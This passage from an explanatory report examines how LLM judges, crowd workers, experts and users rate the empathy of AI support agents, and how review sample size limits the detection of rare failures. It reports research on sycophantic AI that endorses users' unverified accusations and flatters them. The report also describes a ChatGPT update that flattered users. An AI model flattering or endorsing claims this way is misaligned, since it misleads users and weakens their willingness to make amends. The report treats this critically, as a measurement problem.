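| General empathy | 5.00 | 4.03 | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| Empathy for the specific emotion | 4.99 | 3.94 | 4.23 | 3.92 |
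| Sense of security | 5.00 | 3.87 | 4.27 | 3.99 |

The automated judge gave o3-pro's exchanges almost perfect scores. People also rated them well, but lower than the judge did. The gap ranged from 0.4 points on fluency to 1.1 on whether the supporter would make the patient feel calm and safe. The judge also rated o3-pro well above DeepSeek for empathy, while people scored the two almost equally.

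She and her colleagues read the exchanges with the largest gaps and asked Gemini to explain its scores. Its explanations mentioned formality, accurate information and suitable advice. People seemed to care more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's distress. In one exchange, o3-pro's reply pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. This is true and constructive but could put more pressure on somebody already struggling. Gemini's explanations are weak evidence of how it scored the exchanges, since a model can produce a plausible account of a score after the fact.

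The gap looks like a failure of judgement. Missing information probably doesn't explain it, because the exchanges were short and complete. The judge's instructions also covered the issue. They defined general empathy as how warmly the supporter acknowledges and validates the patient's feelings. The rubric for understanding gave, as an example of the lowest score, a supporter who answers a patient's complaint of pain after surgery with cheerful talk of rehabilitation. However, this conclusion relies on the opinions of crowd workers, not patients.

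### A judge that agreed with people about complaints

Judges did much better in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026). A language model played a dissatisfied customer who revealed the story gradually, and seven models each played the service agent. The judge, GPT-5, scored each finished conversation from 1 to 5 on three kinds of fairness taken from research on customer complaints: how the agent treats the customer (interactional), whether the process is clear and credible (procedural), and whether the outcome is proportionate to the harm (distributive).

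Three people scored 200 of the conversations with the same rubric. The table gives the rank correlations and GPT-5's average error.

| Kind of fairness | People with each other | GPT-5 with people | GPT-5's average error in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interactional | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procedural | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Distributive | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

Interactional fairness is similar to whether a reply fits its situation. In one conversation, a hotel guest said that staff had moved her at 1 a.m. because of a broken shower, and that she had started the main hike of her trip exhausted. The agent replied with details of her refund and added, "I'm glad we could make this right". The reply was polite, and the refund came with a $100 credit, but the reply ignored what she had just said.

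The rubric gives a judge specific grounds for marking this down. Under the rubric, a reply should address the customer's concern and emotional state, and it scores lower for generic service language and for repeating information the agent already has. Politeness, fluency and generosity should not raise the score by themselves. The rubric also gives the judge the rules on refunds and goodwill payments, which set out what the agent could offer.

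The rubric, the judge model and the replies all differed between this study and the Japanese one, so the rubric may not be the reason their results differ. Of the three, the judge model seems to matter least. Ng and colleagues tried five judges, including the small and fairly old GPT-4o mini, and the scores from each had a correlation with people's scores of between 0.74 and 0.87. The choice of judge made more difference to the scores themselves, which had average errors of up to 0.76 points.

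How well a judge agrees with people depends heavily on the replies being scored. In the Japanese study, the same judge with the same rubric had correlations with people of 0.59 to 0.79 on DeepSeek's exchanges. On o3-pro's exchanges, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.16 for four qualities and could not be calculated for the other three, because the judge gave every exchange a 5 on those. The seven complaint agents were far more uneven, with average scores from about 2.4 to 3.6, so there were clear differences for the judge and the people to agree on. An operator who wants to rank the replies of one competent agent should expect weaker agreement than Ng and colleagues found.

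*ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of long-term emotional support, had a similar result. Weighted kappa between the judge and human raters was 0.57 for one version of a model and 0.19 for another, whose human ratings clustered near the top of the scale. Exact agreement was higher for the second version (86.7% compared with 70%), so the low kappa mostly reflects this ceiling effect. A ceiling effect doesn't explain the result of the Japanese study, where the judge's scores were also up to one point too high.

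The rubric's effect is the hardest to measure, because none of these studies scored the same replies with both a vague rubric and a specific one. The interview excerpts show that a mismatched rubric alone can produce disagreement, and the Japanese exchanges show that a judge can miss a lack of validation even when the rubric calls for it. A clear rubric probably helps most when it names the tempting mistake, as the complaint rubric does with politeness.

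The complaint study also calls for some caution because GPT-5 played the customer in the main experiment, judged the conversations and was one of the agents. It favoured its own replies only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, while Llama 3.3 favoured its own by 0.27. The customers were simulated and the complaints mostly concerned large American brands, so the results may not apply in places where people expect a different kind of apology.

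### Problems that build up over many turns

Automated judges tend to agree with people less about how an agent handled a long conversation than about its result. In *ToolTurns* (2026), agents used software tools to carry out requests over several turns. Kappa between the judge and people was 0.68 on whether the agent completed the task, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.53 on five aspects of dialogue quality. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.835 over 77,481 decisions about long dialogues, but this measures agreement among three automated judges, which can share the same errors.

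In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. They work for the company that runs the agent, and they used generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns. In one batch, the automated checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another batch of 100 conversations, the checks caught none of 23 defects.

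Those figures are weak evidence about the judge, because the release check behind them did not use the judge's scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The judge's notes are more informative. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, but it could also note a suspected bug, and it did so in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the shopping cart or with confirming the order. The judge had no better category for these problems, so it scored 113 of them under brand voice.

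Zhang and colleagues may be too generous when they conclude that the judge often noticed the defects but had nowhere to record them. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations and found defects in 15 and 9 of them, or 16 different conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations. People miss defects and the two sets of conversations may differ, but many of the notes could be false alarms. The paper doesn't match the notes to the human findings one by one, which an operator would want to do before letting such notes block a release.

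Zhang and colleagues' account of which defects are hard to catch is more convincing. A judge can spot a reply in the wrong language from a single turn. In another test, the customer asked for the price of a flat white, asked two questions about coffee, and then wrote, "ok cool, just confirm my order". To assess the agent's answer, the judge must connect it to an offer from three turns earlier. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the judge a record of what changed at each turn, such as the contents of the cart and any allergy the customer has mentioned, but they haven't tested this.

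A similar record could help with manner. For the customer who has had three apologies, it might list the two earlier apologies and two promises that the bank didn't keep. This could work better than pasting in every past conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) cites research in which evaluation became much less accurate once conversations were longer than models can typically handle at once. However, none of these studies tested whether judges notice a slow change in manner, such as an apology losing its value through repetition.

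### Manners in other languages

A refusal that is acceptable in English can be rude in another language. Human raters for *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that direct rejection is avoided in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi because it seems impolite. The automated judge's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of the ten languages tested, but those labels concerned safety, so the figure doesn't measure how well the judge assessed politeness.

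There is better evidence that a judge's standards shift with the language. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes work by Fu and Liu in which judges assessed the same content in different languages. Agreement between the languages averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The judge may therefore be the reason an operator's Korean agent scores lower than its French one.

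For languages with little training data, judges may not recognise correct usage. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, a 2026 study of Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia), found that judges' scores for correct language had a correlation of only 0.16 with native speakers' scores. The judges slightly preferred the text of GPT-2, a very old model, to that of a modern Russian model, while native speakers gave GPT-2 2.33 and the Russian model 3.82. A judge that misses such a difference is unlikely to detect a reply that is correct but too familiar in tone.

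Automated judges can misjudge a reply even when the text contains all the information they need. In Korean, for example, verb endings show how formally the speaker is addressing the listener. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at BMW and the Korean university KAIST, tested whether in-car assistants kept to a required level of politeness. Automated judges agreed with people 69% of the time and often confused two polite levels, *haeyo* and the more formal *hapsyo*.

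Jeong and colleagues then added software that checks the ending of each sentence before the judge sees it, and agreement rose to 94%. This simple rule fixed errors that more context would not have fixed. But it can only confirm that the assistant used the level its maker chose, not that the level suits a particular driver, which still depends on who is in the car.

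## Are human reviewers a sound standard?

Most of the comparisons so far use human scores as the standard for finding errors in automated ones. But the humans were clinicians in one study, paid strangers in another and the users themselves in a third. These groups can disagree about the same reply because they know and notice different things.

Suppose a customer tells the bank's agent, "Your branch lost my card on purpose because I complained last month." The agent replies, "I'm so sorry. They clearly did this to punish you, and you deserve better." The customer may finally feel understood, and a lay rater may see a warm reply. An expert rater may notice that the agent has confirmed an accusation it knows nothing about, in which case an automated judge can't agree with all three.

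### The 2023 comparison with physicians

The best-known human ratings of AI empathy come from a 2023 study led by John Ayers, which compared 195 answers that physicians had written on a Reddit forum with ChatGPT's answers. According to Quartz, licensed health professionals rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT's answer 78.6% of the time.

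None of these professionals was the patient, and each answer was a single message with no follow-up. The physicians wrote a median of 52 words, while ChatGPT wrote 211. Quartz attributes ChatGPT's advantage to length, which the study can't establish because the answers also differed in content. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with online participants, who also found ChatGPT more empathetic. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation, praise for seeking help and encouragement to follow up. A longer answer has more room for all of these. To separate length from content, researchers would need to include short, caring answers and long, cold ones.

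Raters' beliefs about who wrote an answer can also change their scores. In the repeat study, people gave higher empathy scores to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of the real author. The highest scores went to ChatGPT answers labelled as a physician's. But Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found no significant effect of such labels when 641 people rated relationship advice.

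Hiding the author may not solve this problem. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared answers to questions about medicines, and evaluators at three levels of experience recognised ChatGPT's answers as AI-written at least 98.6% of the time. A company's reviewers usually know they are reading an AI agent's replies, so comparing the scores they give it with scores for human staff is risky.

Newer models show the same pattern as the original ChatGPT. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, published in October 2026, assessors rated answers to Reddit health questions on ten qualities. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings for physicians' answers were negative. GPT-5 did much better than the physicians, but assessors were significantly less satisfied with its empathy than with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These ratings still reflect only outsiders'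 opinions of single answers.

### The person in the conversation

An operator could instead ask the person who received the reply. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared outsiders' scores with users' own. In an earlier project, people had acted out emotional situations with four chatbots and then rated the conversations. For the 2024 study, three new raters on Mechanical Turk read each transcript and answered the same questions. On individual conversations, the users' scores correlated at 0.32 with the outsiders' scores and at 0.59 with GPT-4's.

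GPT-4 had some advantages in this comparison. Its instructions came from a method designed to approximate users' ratings. The crowd workers hardly agreed with each other, with alphas from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for the overall rating, and the researchers had to reject a quarter of the submitted assignments. The chatbots also predated ChatGPT, so their bad replies were probably easier to spot than they would be now. When the researchers averaged the scores for each chatbot, both the crowd workers' and GPT-4's scores were very close to the users' scores (0.97 and 0.99).

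In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) had 109 office workers hold 695 conversations with AI assistants about their own tasks and troubles, and rate the empathy of every reply. GPT-4o then predicted the users' scores for 672 of the conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.37. Its predictions were within one level of the user's score 96% of the time, but users' average ratings were so high that rating every conversation "good" would have achieved 97%.

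The users' comments explain some of the misses. One person typed "simple steps to adopt" and received advice about adopting a child, but meant adopting leadership skills. The same person marked down replies for not offering videos, but had never asked for any. No outside reader, human or automated, could have learned of either wish from the transcript.

Other complaints were easier to see. A participant who felt guilty about suing their sister received an apology and a suggestion to talk to a professional, and called this "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'". After adjusting for other factors, users' overall ratings were about 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale for conversations with at least one poor reply. A reviewer who averages the quality of ten replies could easily underestimate the damage done by one. Reply length had no significant effect on users' ratings.

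Users' ratings can also depend on things other than the reply. *The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) asked people who had discussed a news article with a human or a chatbot whether their partner had "genuine empathy". They rated chatbots lower than humans on this, but rated conversations with chatbots better overall. Chatbot messages carried a visible label, and some people may doubt that a machine can have genuine empathy. GPT-4o wasn't told which partners were chatbots but also gave chatbots lower average scores. However, its scores for individual chatbots had a correlation of only 0.06 with users' scores.

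Outsiders also have trouble reading the customer's emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own texts with the emotions that readers inferred. Both people and language models often misread the writers' emotions. The models did better than people in almost every comparison, and people did better when they were demographically similar to the writer.

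Outside reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong about the user, because they all lack the same information. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), two people rated 990 results from AI agents that operate computers. Their ratings were closer to an automated outside judge's (weighted kappa 0.52 and 0.60) than to the user's. A language model simulated the user, so the study doesn't measure real satisfaction. But the simulated user had the full request, and its ratings separated successful results from failures better. When a company's reviewers agree with its automated judge, it may be partly because both lack information about what the customer wanted.

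One possible remedy is to have raters imagine themselves as the user. *EMPA* describes a small pilot in which raters study a description of the person, then judge whether they would feel understood in that person's place. This could help raters account for a user's known history or temperament, but not for a wish that nobody wrote down.

Real user feedback avoids the guesswork, but it is scarce. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found just 65 explicit dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese AI assistant. They also tested whether 26 language models could predict users' reactions to 2,000 replies, half with positive and half with negative feedback. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good replies but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the bad ones. A model trained on user feedback recognised 72.4% of the bad replies but raised more false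 alarms. Automated judges are therefore lenient by users' standards as well as by clinicians', and training on feedback only partly corrects this.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

Users know best how a reply felt, but they may be poor judges of what it did. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) divides emotional support into three kinds of behaviour. Soothing includes validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth. Reframing offers another way to see the situation, explains a common psychological pattern or disputes the person's view of who is to blame. Endorsement agrees with the person's view of what events mean or who is at fault, or intensifies their emotions.

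The agent could soothe the customer with the lost card by validating their anger, as in "It makes sense that you're angry after waiting so long." It could reframe the delay by pointing out that the post has been slow all month. Writing "They clearly did this to punish you" would endorse a claim about the branch's motives. A rubric needs separate questions for validation and endorsement because an agent can accept a customer's anger without taking a position on those motives.

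Chi and colleagues collected 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two automated judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, checked the replies for nine behaviours of three kinds, including soothing and endorsement, with three behaviours of each kind. They also scored the strength of each behaviour they found. Both judges scored 8,930 replies. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80% to 93% of these replies, and each form of endorsement in 19% to 40%. How much a reply soothed was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed (a correlation of 0.04), so a reviewer can tell almost nothing about endorsement from a warm tone.

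The friend and therapist instructions both increased soothing, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations respectively. The friend instruction increased endorsement by 0.21 and slightly reduced reframing, while the therapist instruction reduced endorsement by 0.10 and increased reframing by 0.22. After adjustment for length, friend and therapist replies no longer differed reliably in soothing, but the difference in endorsement grew. An operator who tells an agent to sound like a friend may therefore get more agreement as well as more warmth.

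To check the judges, two raters from a university counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. In a separate test, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific each read one post and its three replies. Together they rated 90 replies, including the 60 above, with about three raters per reply.

| Comparison | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
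| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two experts with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Lay raters with each other | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The last row gives intraclass correlations for single raters, and the others give weighted kappas.

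On endorsement, the judges agreed with the experts' average more closely than the experts agreed with each other. The experts' average is easier to match than one expert's scores, as with the median ratings in Kumar and colleagues' study, so this does not show that the judges were better. If kappas behaved like simple correlations, a third expert who agreed with each of the first two at 0.40 would agree with their average at about 0.48. If one expert was also stricter than the other, averaging would help a judge that scored in between.

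Averaging may not explain the whole difference, but with only 60 replies, chance could also explain much of it. The 95% interval for the experts' agreement runs from 0.04 to 0.64, and its upper end is almost as high as the judges' figures. Chi and colleagues also selected replies from across the whole range of Qwen's endorsement scores. This widens the spread of what Qwen measures, which probably raises the judges' agreement more than the experts'.

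A judge also can't be shown to be better than the experts when the experts' average is the standard. The lay raters' average agreed with the experts' average at 0.41, about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but this doesn't prove that lay raters are as good as experts.

The rubric may have caused some of the experts' disagreement. Raters first decide whether a behaviour is present, then score its strength from 1 to 4. But for two of the three forms of endorsement, a strength of 1 is defined as no endorsement. A rater who sees the customer's accusation repeated as the customer's own view could reasonably answer either "absent" or "present" with a strength of 1.

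### What the lay raters missed

The two experts agreed that 30 instances of endorsement were present, counting each behaviour separately because one reply can agree about both motives and blame. A majority of lay raters found 18 of the 30 (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%) and left unmarked 86% of the behaviours both experts marked absent. For soothing, the majority's sensitivity was 86% but its specificity was only 59%, so most lay raters often saw comfort where both experts saw none.

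This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that experts judge empathy much more consistently than lay raters do. But the lay raters did notice some differences in style. They correctly identified whether a reply came from the default, friend or therapist version 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, mostly because they recognised the therapist version.

Raters found the friend and therapist replies equally helpful, scoring them 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was well within the half-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Chi and colleagues conclude that important differences in behaviour may not show up in such ratings, which is true, but this comparison is a fairly weak test of it. The two versions differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so helpfulness ratings might have barely changed even if raters disliked endorsement. The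 versions also differed in reframing. A more revealing test would show people two replies to the same post that differ only in whether they endorse the writer's account.

Two raters can't represent clinicians in general, and the lay raters were judging advice to strangers. The study covers only first replies to Reddit posts, and endorsement might increase or fade over a longer conversation. It doesn't measure whether anybody felt or behaved worse afterwards. Endorsement can also be correct. If the bank's records show that the branch did lose the card, the agent should say so.

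### Why users may reward the wrong reply

Experiments on flattery provide the evidence about users that Chi and colleagues' study lacks. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being a person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either backed that person or sided with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with an AI instructed either to take their side or not to.

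Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People who talked to the flattering AI also trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

They also became about 25% more convinced they were in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Some described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

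These experiments compared agreement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so some of the preference may be a dislike of criticism. They also measured people's intentions and the letters they wrote, not whether they reconciled. Still, people in the live experiment rated replies about their own real conflicts, which many researchers regard as the best kind of evidence, and they gave higher ratings to the kind of reply that left people less willing to make amends. An operator that trains an agent on such ratings risks teaching it to flatter, as happened with a ChatGPT update in 2025.

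Making the AI sound warmer and more human didn't significantly change how far it swayed people's judgement of the dispute. Telling them that a person had written the reply didn't either, although it raised their quality ratings by 0.64 points. A rubric that checks only tone would therefore miss the reply's influence on people's judgement, which matters most here.

Users can also undervalue empathy that helps them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested chatbots that coached people to be more physically active. Some participants rated the version without empathy as the most empathetic, although the researchers thought the difference was obvious. The researchers still report that expressed empathy had a positive effect, even on people who may not have wanted a more empathetic coach.

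### Strict, careless and tired reviewers

Reviewers differ in strictness even when they read the same replies. Festor and colleagues measured this with 100 pieces of relationship advice, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Each participant rated five of them. Differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation in scores, while differences between the texts accounted for only 19% to 22%. The rest, about half, combines random error with individual reactions to particular texts.

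If the text accounts for 20% of the variation in single scores, it accounts for about 56% of the variation in averages of five raters' scores, and 79% with fifteen raters. An operator can use somewhat fewer raters if the same people score every reply, because a strict rater is then equally strict with all of them, but this doesn't remove the remaining half of the variation.

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that social qualities are particularly hard to rate consistently. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, 124 people read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and scored them on 18 qualities from the point of view of the person seeking advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of a single score was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. Averaging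 about five scores raised these figures to 0.69, 0.47 and 0.41.

Müller and colleagues regard anything above 0.75 as good. By their formula, reaching 0.75 would take 7 raters per conversation for accuracy, 17 for rapport and 22 for humanness, and few companies use as many as 17.

Their raters also showed a halo effect, in which a general impression determines many separate scores. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and intention to use the system again rose and fell almost together. A reviewer who likes an agent may score it higher on every item, so the scores from a long rubric can provide much less information than its length suggests.

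Müller and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in strictness, because a simpler measure of single-rater reliability was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. This explanation is doubtful because the formula that produced the reliabilities of 0.12 to 0.30 also counts differences in strictness as noise, so strictness alone can't explain the zeros. Festor and colleagues' estimate is better evidence of how much strictness matters.

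Carelessness is easier to measure. Müller and colleagues removed 7 of their 124 submissions after attention checks and similar tests. The median participant answered 180 questions in about 23 minutes, less than 8 seconds each, including the time to read ten conversations. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of their 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall the instructions for a nine-minute task. Some of them may still have considered the advice itself carefully, but an operator who hires lay raters should expect to discard some of their work.

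There is much less evidence about fatigue, which makes a reviewer less careful as a session goes on, or drift, which changes the reviewer's standard over weeks or months. Müller and colleagues took precautions against fatigue but don't report whether scores changed between a participant's first conversation and the last. Short online tasks like theirs would reveal little about drift, and their results don't show how someone would judge tone at the end of an eight-hour shift.

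Yet drift could seriously mislead an operator. Suppose the bank's reviewers become 0.3 points stricter between March and September while the agent and the automated judge stay the same. The judge will seem to have become more lenient, and anyone who looks only at the human scores will think the agent has got worse. To detect this, the bank could slip some of March's conversations into September's queue without telling the reviewers. To measure fatigue, it could assign conversations in random order and compare scores from the start and end of each shift.

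### When disagreement is an error

Some disagreements have a right answer, such as whether the bereaved customer would be at home to sign for her card. If two reviewers agree about what a reply did but one scores it 3 and the other 4, they may only need clearer examples of each score.

Other disagreements reflect differences in what people want. One of Suh and colleagues' participants objected when the AI jumped straight to solutions. Another wrote that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". On a three-point scale, people wanted about 0.7 points more empathy when they had a personal problem than when they needed information. But how much empathy they said they wanted before the conversation didn't significantly predict how they rated it, so the bank couldn't solve this by asking each customer at the start. Stable differences between participants accounted for about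 a fifth of the variation in overall ratings, beyond everything else the researchers had measured.

The bank could separate error from differences in taste by having reviewers score the same replies again several weeks later. If a reviewer contradicts her own earlier scores as often as she contradicts her colleagues, most of the disagreement is noise, and averaging more scores will help. If she is consistent but her colleagues consistently differ from her, they have different standards or tastes. Averaging then hides the disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 average to a 3, which neither reviewer would give. In the studies by Festor, Müller, Chi and their colleagues, no one scored the same text twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement is noise and how much comes from different standards or tastes.

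Endorsement is harder still, because people may disagree sincerely and consistently. The customer who believes that his branch punished him may always prefer the agent to agree, and the expert may always object. Adding raters would make the measurement of both opinions more precise, but it would not settle which one the rubric should follow. The bank has to decide whether to reward agreement with a claim that nobody has verified, and someone has to find out what happened to the card.

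## What can a small sample of conversations reveal?

Reviewers read very few conversations, so even a reviewer with flawless judgement would leave most of them unassessed. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues put the share usually reviewed in contact centres below 5%, and official figures from two large public call centres are much lower.

The Canada Revenue Agency receives more than 30 million calls a year and reviews more than 100,000 recordings, according to its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025). Its staff answered just over 10 million calls in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), so the agency reviews about 1% of the calls its staff answer.

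Managers reviewed an even smaller share of calls on the main telephone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA). The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Controls over the Social Security Administration's National 800-number Service* (2023) reports that managers observed 103,919 calls in the 16 months to June 2021. Staff handled over 58 million calls in an overlapping 24-month period, which implies that managers observed about 0.3% of calls. The agency's target was three observed calls per employee per month. With about 4,600 employees, meeting that target would still have covered only about 0.6% of calls.

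ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026) surveyed 215 British contact centres and was sponsored by a seller of recording software. In the survey, 90% of respondents said that a lack of time to analyse data was a problem, but the report does not give the share of calls reviewed.

All of these figures concern human staff, and the share may differ for AI agents. But what a sample can reveal depends mostly on how many conversations people read, rather than on the share.

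### The chance of seeing a rare problem

Suppose the bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a week, and reviewers read 200 chosen at random. If the agent ignores a customer's mention of a bereavement in 0.1% of conversations, this happens to about 100 customers a week.

If a problem occurs in a share p of conversations, a randomly chosen conversation is free of it with probability 1 − p. All n conversations in a sample are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one case is therefore

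1 − (1 − p)^n

For the bank, this probability is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. In more than four weeks out of five, the reviewers would see no case. They would take five and a half weeks on average to find the first one, and by then about 550 customers would have received such a reply.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the bank needs a sample of n conversations, where 0.999^n is at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.999 gives 2,994.2, so the reviewers must read 2,995 conversations. (The true number is slightly lower, about 2,950, because they never draw the same conversation twice.) At the pace Sayyad and colleagues estimated for human raters, one listener would need 300 to 400 hours to review that many five-minute phone calls.

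| True share of conversations with the problem | Customers affected per week | Chance that 200 readings include a case | Readings for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5,000 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 87% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 18% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 2% | 29,956 |

A weekly sample of 200 is thus very good at revealing common problems and nearly useless for rare ones.

The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every problem they read. Auditors from the SSA Office of the Inspector General listened to 200 calls that managers had already reviewed and found errors in 30. The managers had caught 23 of those 30. If the bank's reviewers also caught 77% of cases, their chance of spotting one among 200 conversations would fall from 18% to 14%, and they would need to read about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance.

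### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the reviewers find no such reply in their 200 conversations. The true rate could still be well above zero. To find out how high, one looks for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, which applies this reasoning to small medical trials, gives the solution:

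upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper limit is close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had never seen a certain complication and might report a risk of zero. They advise using it for more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives 10%, while the exact formula gives 9.5%.

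For the bank's 200 conversations, the limit is 1.5%. So even in a week when reviewers find no failures in the sample, nearly 1,500 customers could have received a reply that ignores their bereavement, which is 15 times the number in the example. Some statistical software reports a limit of 1.8% because it calculates a two-sided interval and allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

If reviewers find one case in a sample of 200, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.75%, or from 13 to 2,750 customers a week. The reviewers would know that the problem exists, which may be enough reason to fix it, but they would have little idea how common it is.

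The bank can combine clean samples from different weeks only if the agent stays the same. After 15 clean weeks it would have read 3,000 conversations, and the upper limit would be 0.1%. If the bank changes the model or its instructions every month, it has to restart the count each time and never gets much beyond 800 conversations.

### The number read and the share read

It is natural to worry that 200 conversations are too few because they are only 0.2% of the total. The usual formula for the margin of error in an estimated rate shows why the share hardly matters:

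margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

N, the total number of conversations, appears only in the last factor, which stays close to 1 unless people read a large part of the total. The table gives the margin for a problem that occurs in 10% of conversations.

| Conversations in total | Conversations read | Share read | Margin of error in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
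| 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 4.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.6 |

A sample of 200 conversations has a margin of error only 0.3 percentage points smaller when it makes up 10% of all conversations than when it makes up 0.02%. A rule such as "review 1% of conversations" therefore gives a large operator far more precision than a small one. Halving the margin of error requires reviewing about four times as many conversations.

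The share of conversations read starts to matter when people read most of them. *Missing data as data* makes this point with crime reports: if 99% of a city's residents report no burglaries, that is stronger evidence than if 10% do. But reading even half the conversations doesn't settle the question. If the bank had only 400 conversations, reviewed 200 of them and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the problem rate would be 1% instead of 1.5%.

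By this measure, Canada's 100,000 reviews are more than enough for a national average, but they don't guarantee that the average is right. The Canada Revenue Agency reported that staff gave accurate information 92% of the time. The Auditor General placed 167 test calls with general tax questions, and staff answered accurately 17% of the time on individual taxes, 54% on business taxes and 56% on benefits. General questions make up about 20% of the agency's calls. Even if staff answered all the remaining calls correctly, they would need to be right on 60% of the general ones to reach 92% overall.

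The test questions may have been harder than the usual ones, and the agency argues that general questions leave less room for precise answers. But its reviewers may also have marked generously. If so, reviewing another 100,000 calls in the same way would reduce the random error in the figure but would not correct for the generous marking.

### Results for each language or customer group

A sample large enough to estimate an overall rate can be far too small to estimate rates for the groups or individuals within it. Social Security observes three calls a month for each employee, or 36 a year. If none of the 36 contains an error, the employee's true error rate could still be as high as 8%.

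Suppose the bank's agent works in five languages and reviewers read 40 conversations in each. If all 40 in one language are clean, the upper limit for that language is 7.2%. If the bank instead draws its 200 conversations in proportion to traffic, a language with 2% of the traffic gets only four, and the upper limit is 53% even if all four are clean. To get the 1.5% limit for every language, the bank must read 200 conversations in each, or 1,000 in all. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, notes that the rule of three can also be applied to age and gender subgroups.

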